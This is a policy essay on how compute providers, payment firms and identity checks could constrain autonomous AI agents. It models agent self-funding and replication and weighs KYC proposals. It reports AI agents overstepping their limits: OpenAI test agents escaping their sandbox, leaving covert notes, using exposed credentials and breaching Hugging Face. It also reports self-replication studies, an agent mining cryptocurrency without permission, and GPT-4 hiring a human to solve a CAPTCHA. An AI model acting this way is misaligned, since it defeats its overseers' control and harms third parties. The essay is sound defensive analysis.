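# Payment, compute rental and account creation as controls on autonomous AI agents

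## What an agent running on open weights still needs from others

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes many steps towards a goal with little supervision. The surrounding software lets the model browse the web, run code, send messages and use paid services. Agents may also delegate tasks to other agents, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by over 100 experts. Most agents have an operator, the person or organisation that runs the agent and is responsible for it. The operator opens the accounts, pays the bills and can stop the agent. Some agents may have no operator, and some operators will not want to stop their agents. Control then falls to the outside firms that rent out computers, move money, host accounts and sell domain names.

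The company that trained the model may not be able to help either. A trained model is a large file of numbers called parameters or weights. The developer of a closed model keeps this file on its own machines and sells access, while the developer of an open-weight model publishes the file so that anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it. The developer can later take down the download page or change the licence, but neither step affects copies people have already downloaded. Users can alter and share those copies without limit, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out, and it is hard to tell how far they have spread. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the spread of risk after a release as irreversible and the built-in safeguards as relatively easy to remove.

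### The OpenAI incident of July 2026

An incident in July 2026 showed what a developer can do while it still holds the weights. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, 198 of which its models had never solved. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. According to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found flaws in a service that the test machines used for installing software. They left one another notes there, reached the internet through it and searched other companies' systems for answers. On 11 July they broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

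The weights stayed on OpenAI's computers throughout. As the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional rightly emphasizes, the agents did not copy their weights or try to procure other computers, so as a last resort somebody could have gone to the machines and cut the power. In its first account of the incident, OpenAI (2026) reported less drastic measures. It said it had deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model involved and restricted researchers' access to it, which no developer can do with weights it has already published.

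OpenAI could stop the test runs, but it was slow to do so. In late May, one of its teams noticed an agent using the improvised message board and some forbidden internet access. OpenAI began stopping the runs on 19 July, eight days after the break-in at Hugging Face. A bank or hosting firm would probably have had less evidence to act on, because it sees only its own part of an agent's activity.

The agents also gained access to accounts that other people had opened. They found 14 Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed online. They relayed traffic through someone's account on one outside service and stored data in an account on another. An identity check at sign-up does not stop an agent from taking over an existing customer's account. OpenAI expects openly available models to reach comparable capabilities soon.

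### The inventory

An agent whose weights are not hosted by a developer still has to get everything else it needs from somewhere. The table lists these needs and how long refusing to supply each one takes to have an effect under ordinary commercial arrangements.

| Need | Who supplies it | Who could refuse | How fast a refusal bites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | A compute provider (a firm that rents out computing power), or whoever lends or buys a machine | The provider; hardly anyone once the machine is in private hands | Minutes, for a rented server |
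| Electricity | The data centre, or a household's power company | Both, though a power company has little reason to notice one machine | At once |
| Money | Customers or a sponsor, through a bank, card network or cryptocurrency wallet | The bank or payment firm; for some wallets, no one | At the next payment; prepaid services run on |
| Accounts | Email, software, freelance and social platforms | The platform | At the next login or request |
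| Network address and domain name | An internet provider or host; a registrar, which sells domain names | The same firms | At once for an address; hours or longer for a domain, while old records expire |
| Human help | Freelancers, acquaintances, people who lend their names | The person, or the platform that finds them | When the next task comes up, perhaps weeks later |

An agent running on open weights needs hardware and electricity above all. Most software is nearly free to copy and run, but large language models need substantial computation for every piece of output. Hyperdimensional calls this need the only intrinsic limit on how far agents can multiply. The amount of hardware required varies greatly by model. Instead of running the weights itself, an agent can buy inference (running a trained model to produce output) from a firm that hosts the same open model. Some of these firms do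 not ask who is buying. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) gives the example of Venice.ai, which sells open-weight inference for cryptocurrency without requiring an account.

Money stands behind most of the other rows. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, define the point at which an agent can do without a sponsor as a break-even condition:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \geq C$$

To support itself, an agent needs its expected revenue over some period, such as a week, to cover its spending on inference, outside tools, rented computers and storage, transaction fees, and failed attempts. A freelance platform that bans the agent lowers its revenue, and a host that refuses it may push it to a more expensive one. A control that blocks only some of the agent's options can therefore still put it out of business if its profit margin is thin. The same control has much less effect on an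 agent with savings or an operator willing to cover its losses.

In April 2026, Qu and colleagues found little evidence that agents could earn enough to support themselves for long. They cited the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on real freelance projects and on which the best early score was 2.5 per cent. Even a high score would not show that agents could support themselves, because the index covers only the finished work and not finding clients, getting paid or covering computing costs. There is little direct evidence of earnings. Qu and colleagues mention an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and took in about $200 in a week, but their source is a LinkedIn post by the agent's builder.

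Even a rich agent can be easy to stop. In the scheme that Qu and colleagues propose, an agent that pays its own way but lives on one host, or behind one account that requires identification, dies when the host or platform shuts it down, whatever its balance. It escapes by making copies elsewhere. Its line then survives if

$$\lambda_{\text{spawn}} > \lambda_{\text{takedown}}$$

that is, if new working copies appear faster than providers remove old ones. With two new copies a week and one removal, the population grows; with the numbers reversed, it dies out. Identity checks slow the left side, because each new server or account takes longer to get. Monitoring speeds up the right. Qu and colleagues conclude that central control can affect how common such agents are but cannot rule them out. That seems correct as far as it goes. Their argument is conceptual, however, with no measured value for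 either rate, and for most policy purposes how common they are is the thing that matters.

### Chokepoints

A chokepoint is a service that many activities must pass through, and whose provider can see and refuse them. The idea owes much to *Weaponised interdependence*, in which the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) set out to explain how the United States could punish foreign companies with no presence on its soil for dealing with Iran. They describe the world economy as networks of nodes, such as banks, and the ties between them. New members tend to join the nodes that already have many ties, because a payment network is more useful the more members it has. Over time, a few hubs come to carry most of the traffic. One such hub is SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to arrange international transfers.

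Whoever has authority over a hub can use its records to see who deals with whom, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, and can limit or penalise its use, which they call the chokepoint effect. One power can exist without the other. In their account, the United States and its allies could both watch and block through financial messaging. On the internet, the United States could watch, but it lacked the domestic institutions to demand that other states be cut out.

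Farrell and Newman's theory concerns states coercing other states, so applying it to agents takes some care. A firm can refuse an agent without any government involvement. Farrell and Newman also exclude markets where many suppliers sell a commodity and buyers need no shared network, since nothing in those markets pulls trade towards a hub. Their model therefore fits card payments well, but it fits renting a server from one of many small hosts rather badly.

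Whether a resource lends itself to control at all depends on four properties, which come from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*:

- It is detectable, so that outsiders can notice its use. Large-scale AI work often takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of power.
- It is excludable, so that a supplier can keep someone from having it. Chips are physical objects; data, algorithms and trained models are much harder to withhold.
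- It is quantifiable, so that a rule can set an amount and someone can check it.
- Few firms supply it. A handful of companies dominate key steps in designing and making AI chips.

Sastry and colleagues focus on industrial-scale computing and recommend excluding small-scale computing from any controls, so their argument for detectability does not apply to one agent on one rented machine. Money in a bank account meets all four of their criteria better than small-scale computing does. Denton's *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* explicitly extends their argument to money. Online accounts are excludable in principle, but the OpenAI agents showed that this offers little protection when credentials are publicly exposed.

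### Knowing the customer and watching the money

In know-your-customer (KYC) checks, a provider verifies who a customer is before and during service, either because it must or by choice. A bank will usually ask a new customer for a name, date of birth, address and identity document, and compare them with independent records. If the customer is a company, the bank also looks for the beneficial owner, the human who ultimately owns or controls it. The bank may ask again later, for instance if the account's activity doesn't match the business its holder described. An agent has no date of birth or passport, so it cannot honestly pass such a check in its own name. But the check only establishes whose account it is, not who or what is giving the instructions.

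Anti-money-laundering (AML) laws make KYC a legal obligation for financial firms rather than just good practice. They also require firms to monitor customers' transactions afterwards, using software and staff to look for patterns that suggest crime, and to block suspect transactions or report them to a government agency. Sanctions law also forbids business with listed people and organisations. Denton notes that these duties already apply to major clearing banks, card networks, payment-messaging services and exchanges, which is why he sees a ready-made mechanism for agents. However, AML rules are meant to find the proceeds of crime and the funding of terrorism, so a compliance officer would have no reason to report an agent that earns lawful fees through the account of a customer with valid identity documents.

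### Who answers for the agent

Debates about these controls often run together three situations in which the same check gives quite different results.

In one case, the agent has no operator. The owner may have died, lost interest or deliberately released it. In *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a speculative work about agents that outlive their owners, the agent trades, sells analysis or launches crypto tokens, and spends the income on the inference and storage that keep it running. The owner sets the goal and collects the surplus, but the agent can keep earning and spending without the owner. Spore.fun, which launched in 2024, already runs agents with their own wallets and social-media accounts. Qu and colleagues consider most systems of this sort fragile because they depend on a single source of income, typically joke cryptocurrencies. Without an operator, nobody can show a passport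 on the agent's behalf, and there is no one to sue or deter.

An agent may also use a front, a person or company that holds accounts, contracts or property in its own name for the agent. The front may knowingly take a fee, or the agent may have deceived it, but the paperwork is genuine in both cases. Agents can already find people to hire. Qu and colleagues point to RentaHuman, a platform where agents engage humans for physical tasks, and Denton recalls that in 2023 GPT-4 hired a worker through Taskrabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to tell humans from machines. Lending one's name for a year is a much bigger commitment than solving a puzzle, however, and a front can get nervous, talk to the police or keep the money.

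A willing operator passes every check truthfully and wants the agent to gain as much as it can. Qu and colleagues explain the commercial motive. Account suspensions and changes of platform policy threaten a deployed agent's income, so an operator who makes it less dependent on any one platform can expect to earn more. The operator might have every copy pay into a shared wallet, or take a share of each copy's surplus. Other motives are worse. After the OpenAI incident, Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* reports, the company's researcher Michael Dalton said that attackers would deliberately deploy groups of agents like these. Legal action is possible against a willing operator, unlike an absent one, but an identity check finds nothing wrong. A willing operator can also become an absent one. Hyperdimensional reports meetings with people, some of them well-resourced,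 who intend to release self-supporting swarms of agents. They would be willing operators at release but would soon stop operating the agents at all.

### Cutting off and capping

A provider at a chokepoint can cut an agent off, or it can leave the agent running and limit how much money it holds, how much it spends per day and how many servers it rents. Denton suggests both, with value limits on agents' wallets in ordinary times and powers to cut agents off in emergencies.

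Cutting off an agent requires someone to decide that a particular customer is, or fronts for, an agent that has to be stopped, and it requires other providers to refuse that customer too. This approach suits an agent with no operator, because its lack of identity documents already gives providers a reason to refuse. A cap on how much a customer can rent doesn't require judging the agent, so a provider could apply it to a willing operator who has done nothing wrong. But someone has to add up the operator's usage across accounts. A limit of ten servers per account does little to restrict an operator with forty accounts across six providers, unless someone can tell that all forty belong to the same person. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks make that possible when the operator signs up in their own name, but accounts opened through fronts are harder to link to the operator.

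The choice between a ban and a cap may also affect how agents behave. Hyperdimensional opposes a blanket ban on self-supporting agents, arguing that an agent shut out of lawful work would turn to crime for income, much as prohibition worsened the drug trade. A cap would still let agents earn money lawfully. But the drug comparison is only an analogy, and an agent built to earn as much as possible would also have a reason to evade a cap.

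## How much hardware an agent needs and whether it must rent it

A limit on rented servers only affects an agent that rents servers. Whether it has to depends mainly on the size of its model, because the chips must hold all of the model's parameters in fast memory. The parameters alone take up roughly

$$\text{memory in gigabytes} \approx \frac{\text{parameters in billions} \times \text{bits per parameter}}{8}$$

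Developers usually publish weights at 16 or 8 bits per parameter. Other people often compress them to 4 bits, which makes the model somewhat less accurate. The text the agent is working on also takes up memory, and can take up a lot on a long task.

### Renting a leading model

GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z-AI, has about 743 billion parameters, so at 8 bits per parameter it needs about 743 gigabytes of memory. vLLM's *GLM-5.2*, a guide from the makers of a widely used program for serving models, recommends eight NVIDIA H200s, which are GPUs (the graphics processors that run most large AI models) with 141 gigabytes of memory each. Eight H200s fit in one server. A 4-bit version of the model takes about 465 gigabytes, and NVIDIA lists four of its newer B200 chips as enough to run it.

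Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in late 2026, is nearly four times larger, with 2.8 trillion parameters according to its download page (Moonshot AI, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*). The Chinese technology reporter 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, puts the weights at 5.6 terabytes uncompressed and 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits, and more or less rules out running them on consumer graphics cards. The actual files may be slightly larger, because the software developer Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives 1.56 terabytes for the previous version, which has the same number of parameters. At 1.4 or 1.56 terabytes, the model is too large for the memory of one server of eight H200s and needs a second.

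Both models use only some of their parameters for each token, the small piece of text a model reads or writes in one step. GLM-5.2 uses 39 billion of its 743 billion. This makes the models faster, but all their parameters still have to be in memory.

| Model | Memory for the weights | Hardware | Rent per day at $2.50 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 1.4 TB at 4 bits | 16 H200s in two servers | $960 |
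| GLM-5.2 | About 743 GB at 8 bits | 8 H200s in one server | $480 |
| Gemma 4 26B, a small model from Google | About 13 GB at 4 bits | One good gaming graphics card | None |

Rental prices change quickly. Clark's *Import AI 467* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as saying that $250,000 a year is 15 times the spot price of an H100, an older chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. That puts the spot price at about $1.90 an hour. A spot price buys spare capacity that the provider can take back at short notice, and H200s generally cost more than H100s, so $2.50 an hour seems a fair round figure for an H200 that an agent could count on keeping. A server with eight H200s then costs 8 × $2.50 × 24 = $480 a day, or $365 at $1.90 an hour.

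But a single agent does not have to pay for a whole server. *GLM 5.2 W4AFP8*, which documents a compressed version of the model, reports that eight H200s generate 75 tokens a second for one request and 658 a second in total for 16 simultaneous requests. Sixteen agents could therefore share the server at about 41 tokens a second and $30 a day each. Firms that sell inference by the token spread the cost of their servers over many customers in the same way.

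The blogging agent that Qu and colleagues mention took in about $29 a day, which is about a seventeenth of the cost of a server but nearly enough for a one-sixteenth share of it. Only the agent's builder has vouched for this figure, but it suggests that whether an agent can cover its costs depends as much on how cheaply it can share hardware as on how well it works.

Agents might not keep a comfortable margin for long, because anyone can download the same weights and rent the same chips. If running GLM-5.2 for $480 a day brought in $600, other people would do it too, until rents rose or the pay for the work fell. Patel expects rents to rise in something like this way. He argues that if an H100 could do the work of a good software engineer, its owner could charge what that work is worth. An agent with no operator would pay the same rent as everyone else, and any lasting advantage would probably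 have to come from work that lawful competitors won't do.

### A simple growth model

An agent that makes a profit can spend it on more copies of itself. The following model is an illustration with invented figures. Each copy earns *r* dollars a day and costs *c* to run. Banks and payment firms freeze a share *f* of its income. The agent spends all of its remaining profit on new copies, which cost *s* each to start, and providers shut down a fraction *d* of the copies every day. The number of copies then grows at a daily rate of

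$$g = \frac{(1-f)r - c}{s} - d$$

The fraction is the number of new copies each existing copy can pay for per day. It corresponds to the spawning rate in Qu and colleagues' survival condition, and *d* corresponds to the takedown rate.

Suppose *r* is $600, *c* is $480, *s* is $1,000 and *d* is 5 per cent. If nobody freezes any income, each copy has $120 a day left after paying for its server, which buys 0.12 of a new copy. The population grows by 12 − 5 = 7 per cent a day and doubles in about ten days. If payment firms freeze 20 per cent of the income, each copy receives $480 a day, which covers its server but leaves nothing for new copies, so the population shrinks by 5 per cent a day and halves in about two weeks.

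Each kind of control changes a different term. The last column of the table gives the value of each term at which growth stops if the others stay the same.

| Term | What moves it | Starting value | Growth stops at |
|---|---|---|---|
| *f*, share of income frozen | Banks, card networks and stablecoin issuers (companies that issue dollar-like crypto tokens) blocking payments | 0 | 12% |
| *r*, daily income | Freelance, sales and social platforms closing accounts | $600 | $530 |
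| *c*, daily running cost | Refusals that push the agent to more expensive hosts | $480 | $550 |
| *s*, cost of a new copy | Identity checks at sign-up, if the agent must pay for a front or documents | $1,000 | $2,400 |
| *d*, daily shutdown rate | Hosts watching for agents and removing them | 5% | 12% |

On these figures, a modest fall in income or rise in running costs limits growth more than a large increase in the cost of signing up. A 15 per cent rise in rent would stop the growth, but identity checks would have to more than double the price of a new copy to do the same. This depends on the margin being thin. If each copy earned $1,500 a day, payment firms would have to freeze about 65 per cent of its income to stop the growth. Sharing a server also widens the margin because it lowers *c*, though one shutdown then removes every copy on that server.

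A limit on how many servers each customer may rent caps the population of copies, but the copies multiply as before until they reach that cap. The formula does not include this limit.

The model is also too simple in other ways. Copies of the same agent compete for the same customers, so *r* should fall as they multiply. Shutdowns probably come in batches, since a host that learns to recognise one copy can search for the rest. The model also leaves out any money a willing operator might provide.

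### Owned hardware

An operator who owns a suitable machine doesn't need a compute provider. For a leading model, such a machine is expensive and hard to power at home. Eight H200s draw up to 5.6 kilowatts before cooling, more than an ordinary household socket can supply, and renting the same chips for a year would cost about $175,000. The people and companies that can afford such a server usually have an address and assets, so a court could still enforce orders against them.

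Small models can run on hardware that people already own. Millions have a graphics card that could run a 26-billion-parameter model, and the shops that sold those cards had no reason to ask what they would be used for. Even cheaper hardware works to some extent. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) put a one-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 on a small computer with 4 gigabytes of memory that already controlled the lights in his house. The compressed model was a 768-megabyte file. It wrote about 13 tokens a second, which is faster than he reads and adds up to over a million tokens a day.

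Saxton's model did less well on accuracy. It scored six out of eight on six prompts, using a marking scheme he had written beforehand. When he gave it a list of three devices and told it to refuse requests for any others, it issued a command to switch on an unlisted garage light. He thought the four-billion-parameter version would probably have passed, but it needed more memory than the computer had free. Six prompts on one evening are a small test, though a model that makes this sort of mistake would struggle to run a business unattended.

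Owned hardware also depends on a person to keep it running. If an agent's operator dies or loses interest, a machine in the operator's home runs only until someone stops paying the electricity bill or notices the machine and turns it off.

### Hijacked machines

An agent that takes over other people's computers pays for neither rental nor electricity. Several groups have tested whether agents can copy themselves onto new machines. Results have steadily improved, although the agents had some help in nearly all the tests.

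In December 2024 researchers at Fudan University reported that agents built on two open-weight models had made separate, working copies of themselves. The agent using Meta's Llama 3.1 70B succeeded in 50 per cent of trials and the one using Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B in 90 per cent. In March 2025 Fudan researchers reported the same ability in 11 of 32 systems, including some small enough to run on a personal computer. The agents copied files and started programs on computers the researchers had given them, which is routine work for a system administrator and did not require breaking into anything.

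RepliBench, a set of tests from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), divided the problem into parts. The leading models of the time consistently did well at obtaining computing power, including navigating compute providers' websites. They struggled to copy themselves onto the machines and to keep their access. The results are old, but they suggest that renting was among the easier steps for an agent, at least where no identity check was required.

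In May 2026 Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, tested agents on actual break-ins. The agents entered remote computers, installed the necessary software, copied a model's weights onto them and started a replica, which then attacked other machines. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes an expert who says the success rate rose over 12 months from 6 to 81 per cent with Anthropic's leading models and from 0 to 33 per cent with OpenAI's. The Decoder describes one run in which an agent based on the open-weight model Qwen 3.6 left copies in Canada, the United States, Finland and India.

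The 81 per cent figure is for an agent that calls Claude, a closed model. Such an agent can install another model on a stranger's computer but cannot copy Claude itself. The Qwen run comes closer to real self-replication.

The targets were also easy. Euronews (2026) reports that the researchers had planted security flaws in them. Live in the Future adds that the agents were explicitly told to replicate, that no human reviewed their commands and that the target machines already had GPUs that could run a model. Jamieson O'Reilly, an expert in offensive security quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared many of the test environments to "soft jelly". He valued the research but thought that even a medium level of monitoring in a real company could make the outcome look much less frightening.

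Monitoring could detect the traffic from copying a model. Sending the 465-gigabyte version of GLM-5.2 over a 100-megabit-per-second connection takes about ten hours, which a company's network staff have a fair chance of noticing. A 13-gigabyte model takes about 17 minutes and moves no more data than a few films. Small models are therefore much easier to spread unnoticed, as well as easier to find hardware for.

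Researchers at the University of Toronto and partner institutions built a prototype worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer without human help. According to Clark, it runs an open-weight model from 2025 on a single 80-gigabyte GPU and uses the GPUs it captures to plan further attacks. It found weaknesses in about 80 per cent of cases, exploited about 53 per cent of those and then copied itself 88 per cent of the time, which gives an overall success rate of about 37 per cent. The researchers had supplied ready-made tools for each stage, including the copying. An 80-gigabyte GPU is data-centre equipment, so the worm could not run its model on the computers in most homes and offices.

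#### The TV boxes

In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026), Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman tested whether an agent could do without such equipment. They bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each and connected them to run Gemma 4 26B. Each box had 4 gigabytes of memory and held a few layers of the model. Together, the boxes generated 0.39 tokens a second, or about 34,000 a day.

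This showed that cheap household devices can hold a useful model between them, but the researchers set the devices up by hand, so it did not show that an agent could get onto them. The arrangement is also fragile, because each device holds a part of the model that the others need. If one goes offline, that copy of the model stops unless there is a spare. If each device had a 2 per cent chance of going offline on a given day, a group of 15 without spares would fail about one day in four.

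Zhou and Freeman tested spreading separately, on eight simulated Android devices in a closed network. GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials. It reached seven in the fifth, according to 量子位's Chinese-language article *Claude团队又搞事* (2026). The researchers had left a maintenance port unlocked on every device, which, as Saxton notes, makes the results an upper bound. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) likewise describes simplified tests with some security steps removed.

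GLM-5.2, which was far too large for the devices, did not copy itself in these trials either. According to the Taiwanese reporter 林 (2026), in *Anthropic測AI跨裝置複製，電視盒與雲端實驗各做到哪一步？*, it ran on a separate server throughout and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the devices. When three smaller models that might have fitted on the devices took over its role, none of them got a single device working.

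Zhou and Freeman expect that gap to close soon. They project that small models will match GLM-5.2's performance at replication by the end of 2026 if those models keep improving at their past rate. In another test, a nine-billion-parameter model got inference running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. Agents may also improve without a better model. 量子位 reports that the success rate for setting up a model rose from 45 per cent to as much as 84 per cent when each generation passed its notes on fixing errors to the next.

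An agent that hijacks machines pays no rent, so a new copy costs it almost no money and freezing its payments has no effect. Its growth then depends on how many machines each copy can capture in a day and how many the owners clean, update or unplug. Zhou and Freeman think such a replicator might double within days, which is comparable to the ten days in the rental example. Device makers, internet providers and households would have to stop it, and many households have probably never installed an update on their TV box.

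### What an agent gives up by not renting

The best open-weight models are close to the best closed ones on some tests. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which sets tasks for agents using a computer's command line, 问舟 reports 65.7 per cent for Kimi K3.1 Pro, compared with 66.4 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Kimi does less well on Agent Arena, a ranking based on real users' sessions, where it comes first among open-weight models but thirteenth overall. An agent that can't rent hardware loses access to open-weight models of this class unless it has a rich owner or captures a data-centre server.

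An agent running on the TV boxes also loses speed. GLM-5.2 on a rented server writes about 190 times as fast as the model on the boxes. A job of 45,000 tokens would take ten minutes on the server and 32 hours on the boxes, assuming the smaller model needed no more attempts. A home graphics card is much faster than the boxes, so an agent using one with the owner's permission loses less speed, but it is still limited to a small model.

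Even millions of hijacked devices provide little computing power for running a model. Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices, contained more than two million at its peak, mostly TV boxes and cheap routers. Anthropic's researchers calculated that a network of this size could run about 133,000 copies of the 26-billion-parameter model, with 15 devices running each copy. 量子位 reports that this would equal about 40 H100s. That estimate may be too high, because the article assumes 80,000 tokens a second across the network, while 133,000 copies at 0.39 tokens a second each would write only about 52,000. A customer with a funded account could rent 40 H100s for about $1,800 a day, at $1.90 an hour each.

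A provider can switch off forty rented H100s in minutes, but nobody can switch off two million TV boxes that quickly. How much an agent gives up by not renting depends on its goal. If it sells its work, it has to compete with agents that run better models on faster chips, and it would probably lose most of the customers to them. If it only has to keep existing, it can be slow and fail often, provided that it replaces lost copies quickly enough.

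Some kinds of income, such as cryptocurrency mining, also suit stolen hardware. Mining may not cover the rent on a good GPU, but on somebody else's GPU all of the income is profit. In a December 2025 study mentioned by Live Science, scientists linked with Alibaba described an experimental agent that left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. An agent could avoid both poor hardware and rent by hijacking data-centre GPUs, as the Toronto worm is designed to do, but a company paying for an expensive chip is fairly likely to check how it is being used.

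For now, refusing to rent hardware to an agent probably removes most of its lawful earning power, but may not be enough to eliminate the agent. Refusal would have less effect on earnings if a model with under 30 billion parameters could both spread by itself and do well-paid work. Zhou and Freeman's forecast covers only the ability to spread.

### Agents that depend on a hosted model

Many agents consist only of instructions, saved notes and a program that sends requests to a model on another company's computers. Such an agent might take up a few megabytes, so it can copy itself in seconds and run on almost any server, including the cheapest. In the growth model, *s* falls close to zero and *c* is mostly the price of tokens. These agents could multiply much faster than agents that store and run their own model.

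They are also much easier to stop. Every request goes through the model's provider, usually with an access key tied to a paying account. If the provider revokes the key, every copy using it stops at its next request, wherever it is running. The provider may also be able to see hundreds of customers sending the same unusual instructions, and close their accounts together. This can raise *d* from 5 per cent to nearly 100 per cent in an afternoon.

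How much this achieves depends on which model the agent uses. Only Anthropic and its cloud partners can offer Claude, so an agent that they all refuse has to switch to a different model, which may be worse at the agent's task. An agent that uses a hosted open-weight model can move to another host and keep the same model and instructions, and some markets for computing power don't require identification. Stolen keys help the agent in both cases, because each provider has to find and revoke the stolen keys to its own service.

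The Anthropic trials had the same kind of dependence, because GLM-5.2 directed the work from an outside server. Switching off that server would have ended the spread and left some devices with a small model and nothing to direct it. The Toronto researchers, by contrast, stress that their worm uses no hosted model that a vendor could monitor or revoke.

An agent could also combine the two designs, using a hosted model for difficult work and keeping a small one on its own machine as a backup. If the provider cut off the agent's access, the backup would have to find another provider, open or steal an account and connect the agent to it. Zhou and Freeman found that models of 30 billion parameters and under could complete many of the individual steps of replication but made mistakes when they had to carry out several in sequence. A backup of that size would probably have the same difficulty.

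## Identity checks on customers who rent computing power

A firm that sells inference receives the text of every request its customers send. A compute provider usually knows much less, because it receives an order for machines and the customer decides what to run on them. An agent that rents chips to run its own copy of a model therefore has more privacy than one that calls a hosted model, though the provider can still end the rental. What the provider knows and what it can do about it change during the rental.

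### From sign-up to suspension

At sign-up the customer gives a name, an email address, a phone number and a billing address. The provider's systems also record the customer's internet address, device and language, and some providers collect government identity documents. This list comes from *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), which compares the privacy policies of large and small providers. It notes that customers can fake much of this information, and that websites were already offering AI-generated photos of false identity documents. Providers can refuse a customer most easily at sign-up, but that is also when they have the least information about the customer.

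Payment gives the provider a card number or bank account. For a small customer this is probably the stronger check, because a bank has already identified the account holder. But the provider also inherits the bank's mistakes, so a stolen card works until its owner notices. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, expect orders worth tens of millions of dollars to go through a sales team, which may already do something like KYC to make sure of being paid. Sales staff are unlikely to contact a customer who wants one server for $480 a day.

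The provider then allocates the machines, a step called provisioning. The customer chooses the type and number of chips but cannot lie about either, because the provider supplies them. This makes provisioning a natural point at which to cap how much a customer can rent. A provider could, for example, limit every new account to one server until the customer has paid two monthly bills.

While the customer uses the machines, the provider records the hours for billing and monitors power, temperature and network traffic to keep the equipment working. It normally cannot read the customer's code or data. Some customers rent "bare metal", a whole machine on which they control all the software, and the provider then sees even less. In either case, the provider controls the network, so it can always disconnect the machine.

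A provider can close a customer's account, switch off one job, reduce the number of chips or slow the service until the customer explains what it is doing. Heim and colleagues describe closing accounts as highly feasible and already common. They are much less positive about stopping a particular model, including one that spreads like a computer worm. A provider currently cannot do that without looking at the customer's code or data.

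A provider can remove an agent within minutes once it knows which account to close, but it will rarely find the account by itself. More often, a victim or another company will probably report attacks from an internet address, and the provider will look up who was renting that address at the time, so an agent that harms nobody won't be found this way.

### The KYC proposals of 2023 and 2024

When Egan and Heim wrote, American cloud firms had no duty to verify their customers' identities before renting them advanced chips. They proposed that the US government create one, modelled on the duty banks have. The provider would collect a company's proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number and list of directors. It would also collect the dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and identity numbers of senior staff and beneficial owners, and check all this information against government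 registries. The provider would ask what the computing power was for, watch for use that didn't match the stated purpose, and report customers who matched a high-risk profile.

One suggested warning sign is a customer whose source of funds is unclear. Such a customer could be asked for an explanation and then lose access. The scheme applies only above a threshold, however, so an agent living on cryptocurrency income with no operator would never face this test, though it might well fail it. Egan and Heim suggest starting with a threshold equal to the number of calculations needed to train a model like GPT-4, whose training cost an estimated $50 million. Providers can work out a customer's running total from the chip-hours on its bills, and would set warnings at, say, 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold. An agent spending $480 a day on a server would take about 140 years to trigger the first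 warning and about 285 to spend $50 million. Calculations have become cheaper since 2023, but not by enough to bring either point within an agent's likely lifetime.

The threshold suits the paper's aim of finding companies that train the most powerful models. Egan and Heim leave inference for later work. In a footnote, they mention an AI model that behaves like a worm and seeks more computing power to copy itself, and they argue that checks should confirm that whoever obtains the power is a legitimate legal entity. But their scheme would check this only if the worm began training a frontier model.

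Heim and colleagues broadened the proposal from identity checks to four roles for compute providers:

- **Securers** protect models and data from theft. This comes too late for weights that are already public, though better security would also make it harder for an agent to hijack a data-centre server.
- **Record keepers** store information on who used what, so that investigators can trace an incident to a customer afterwards.
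- **Verifiers** actively check identities, the type of work and the amount of computing used.
- **Enforcers** restrict or refuse service to customers who break the rules.

Record keeping is the cheapest of these measures to extend to small customers, since providers already hold most of the data for billing. The records would help police find a willing operator or a front after something went wrong, but for an agent with no operator they would lead to an invented name or a stolen card.

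Both papers answer the objection about cost by keeping the number of affected customers small. The precedent from banking is discouraging. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial firms spent $274.1 billion worldwide on financial-crime compliance in 2022, including $40.7 billion in the United States. A scheme for the handful of firms that train frontier models would cost a tiny fraction of this, and those firms can afford it. A scheme that checked customers renting a single server could not limit its cost in this way, because it would cover too many people.

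Later proposals still focus mostly on training. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes KYC among 11 mechanisms for a global "pause button". This would stop training runs above a set size but would not stop a small agent from running.

### What a provider can tell without reading the data

Workload classification means using outside signs to work out what kind of job a customer is running. The simplest method uses only the order. A customer who asks for tens of thousands of AI chips on a fast network is probably going to train a large model. Further signs come from the machines themselves. According to Heim and colleagues, training keeps the chips steadily busy and sends heavy, regular traffic between servers but little to the outside internet. Inference typically uses the chips more unevenly. Counters on the chips can also show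 the precision of the arithmetic, which helps separate AI from scientific computing because AI jobs tend to use lower precision.

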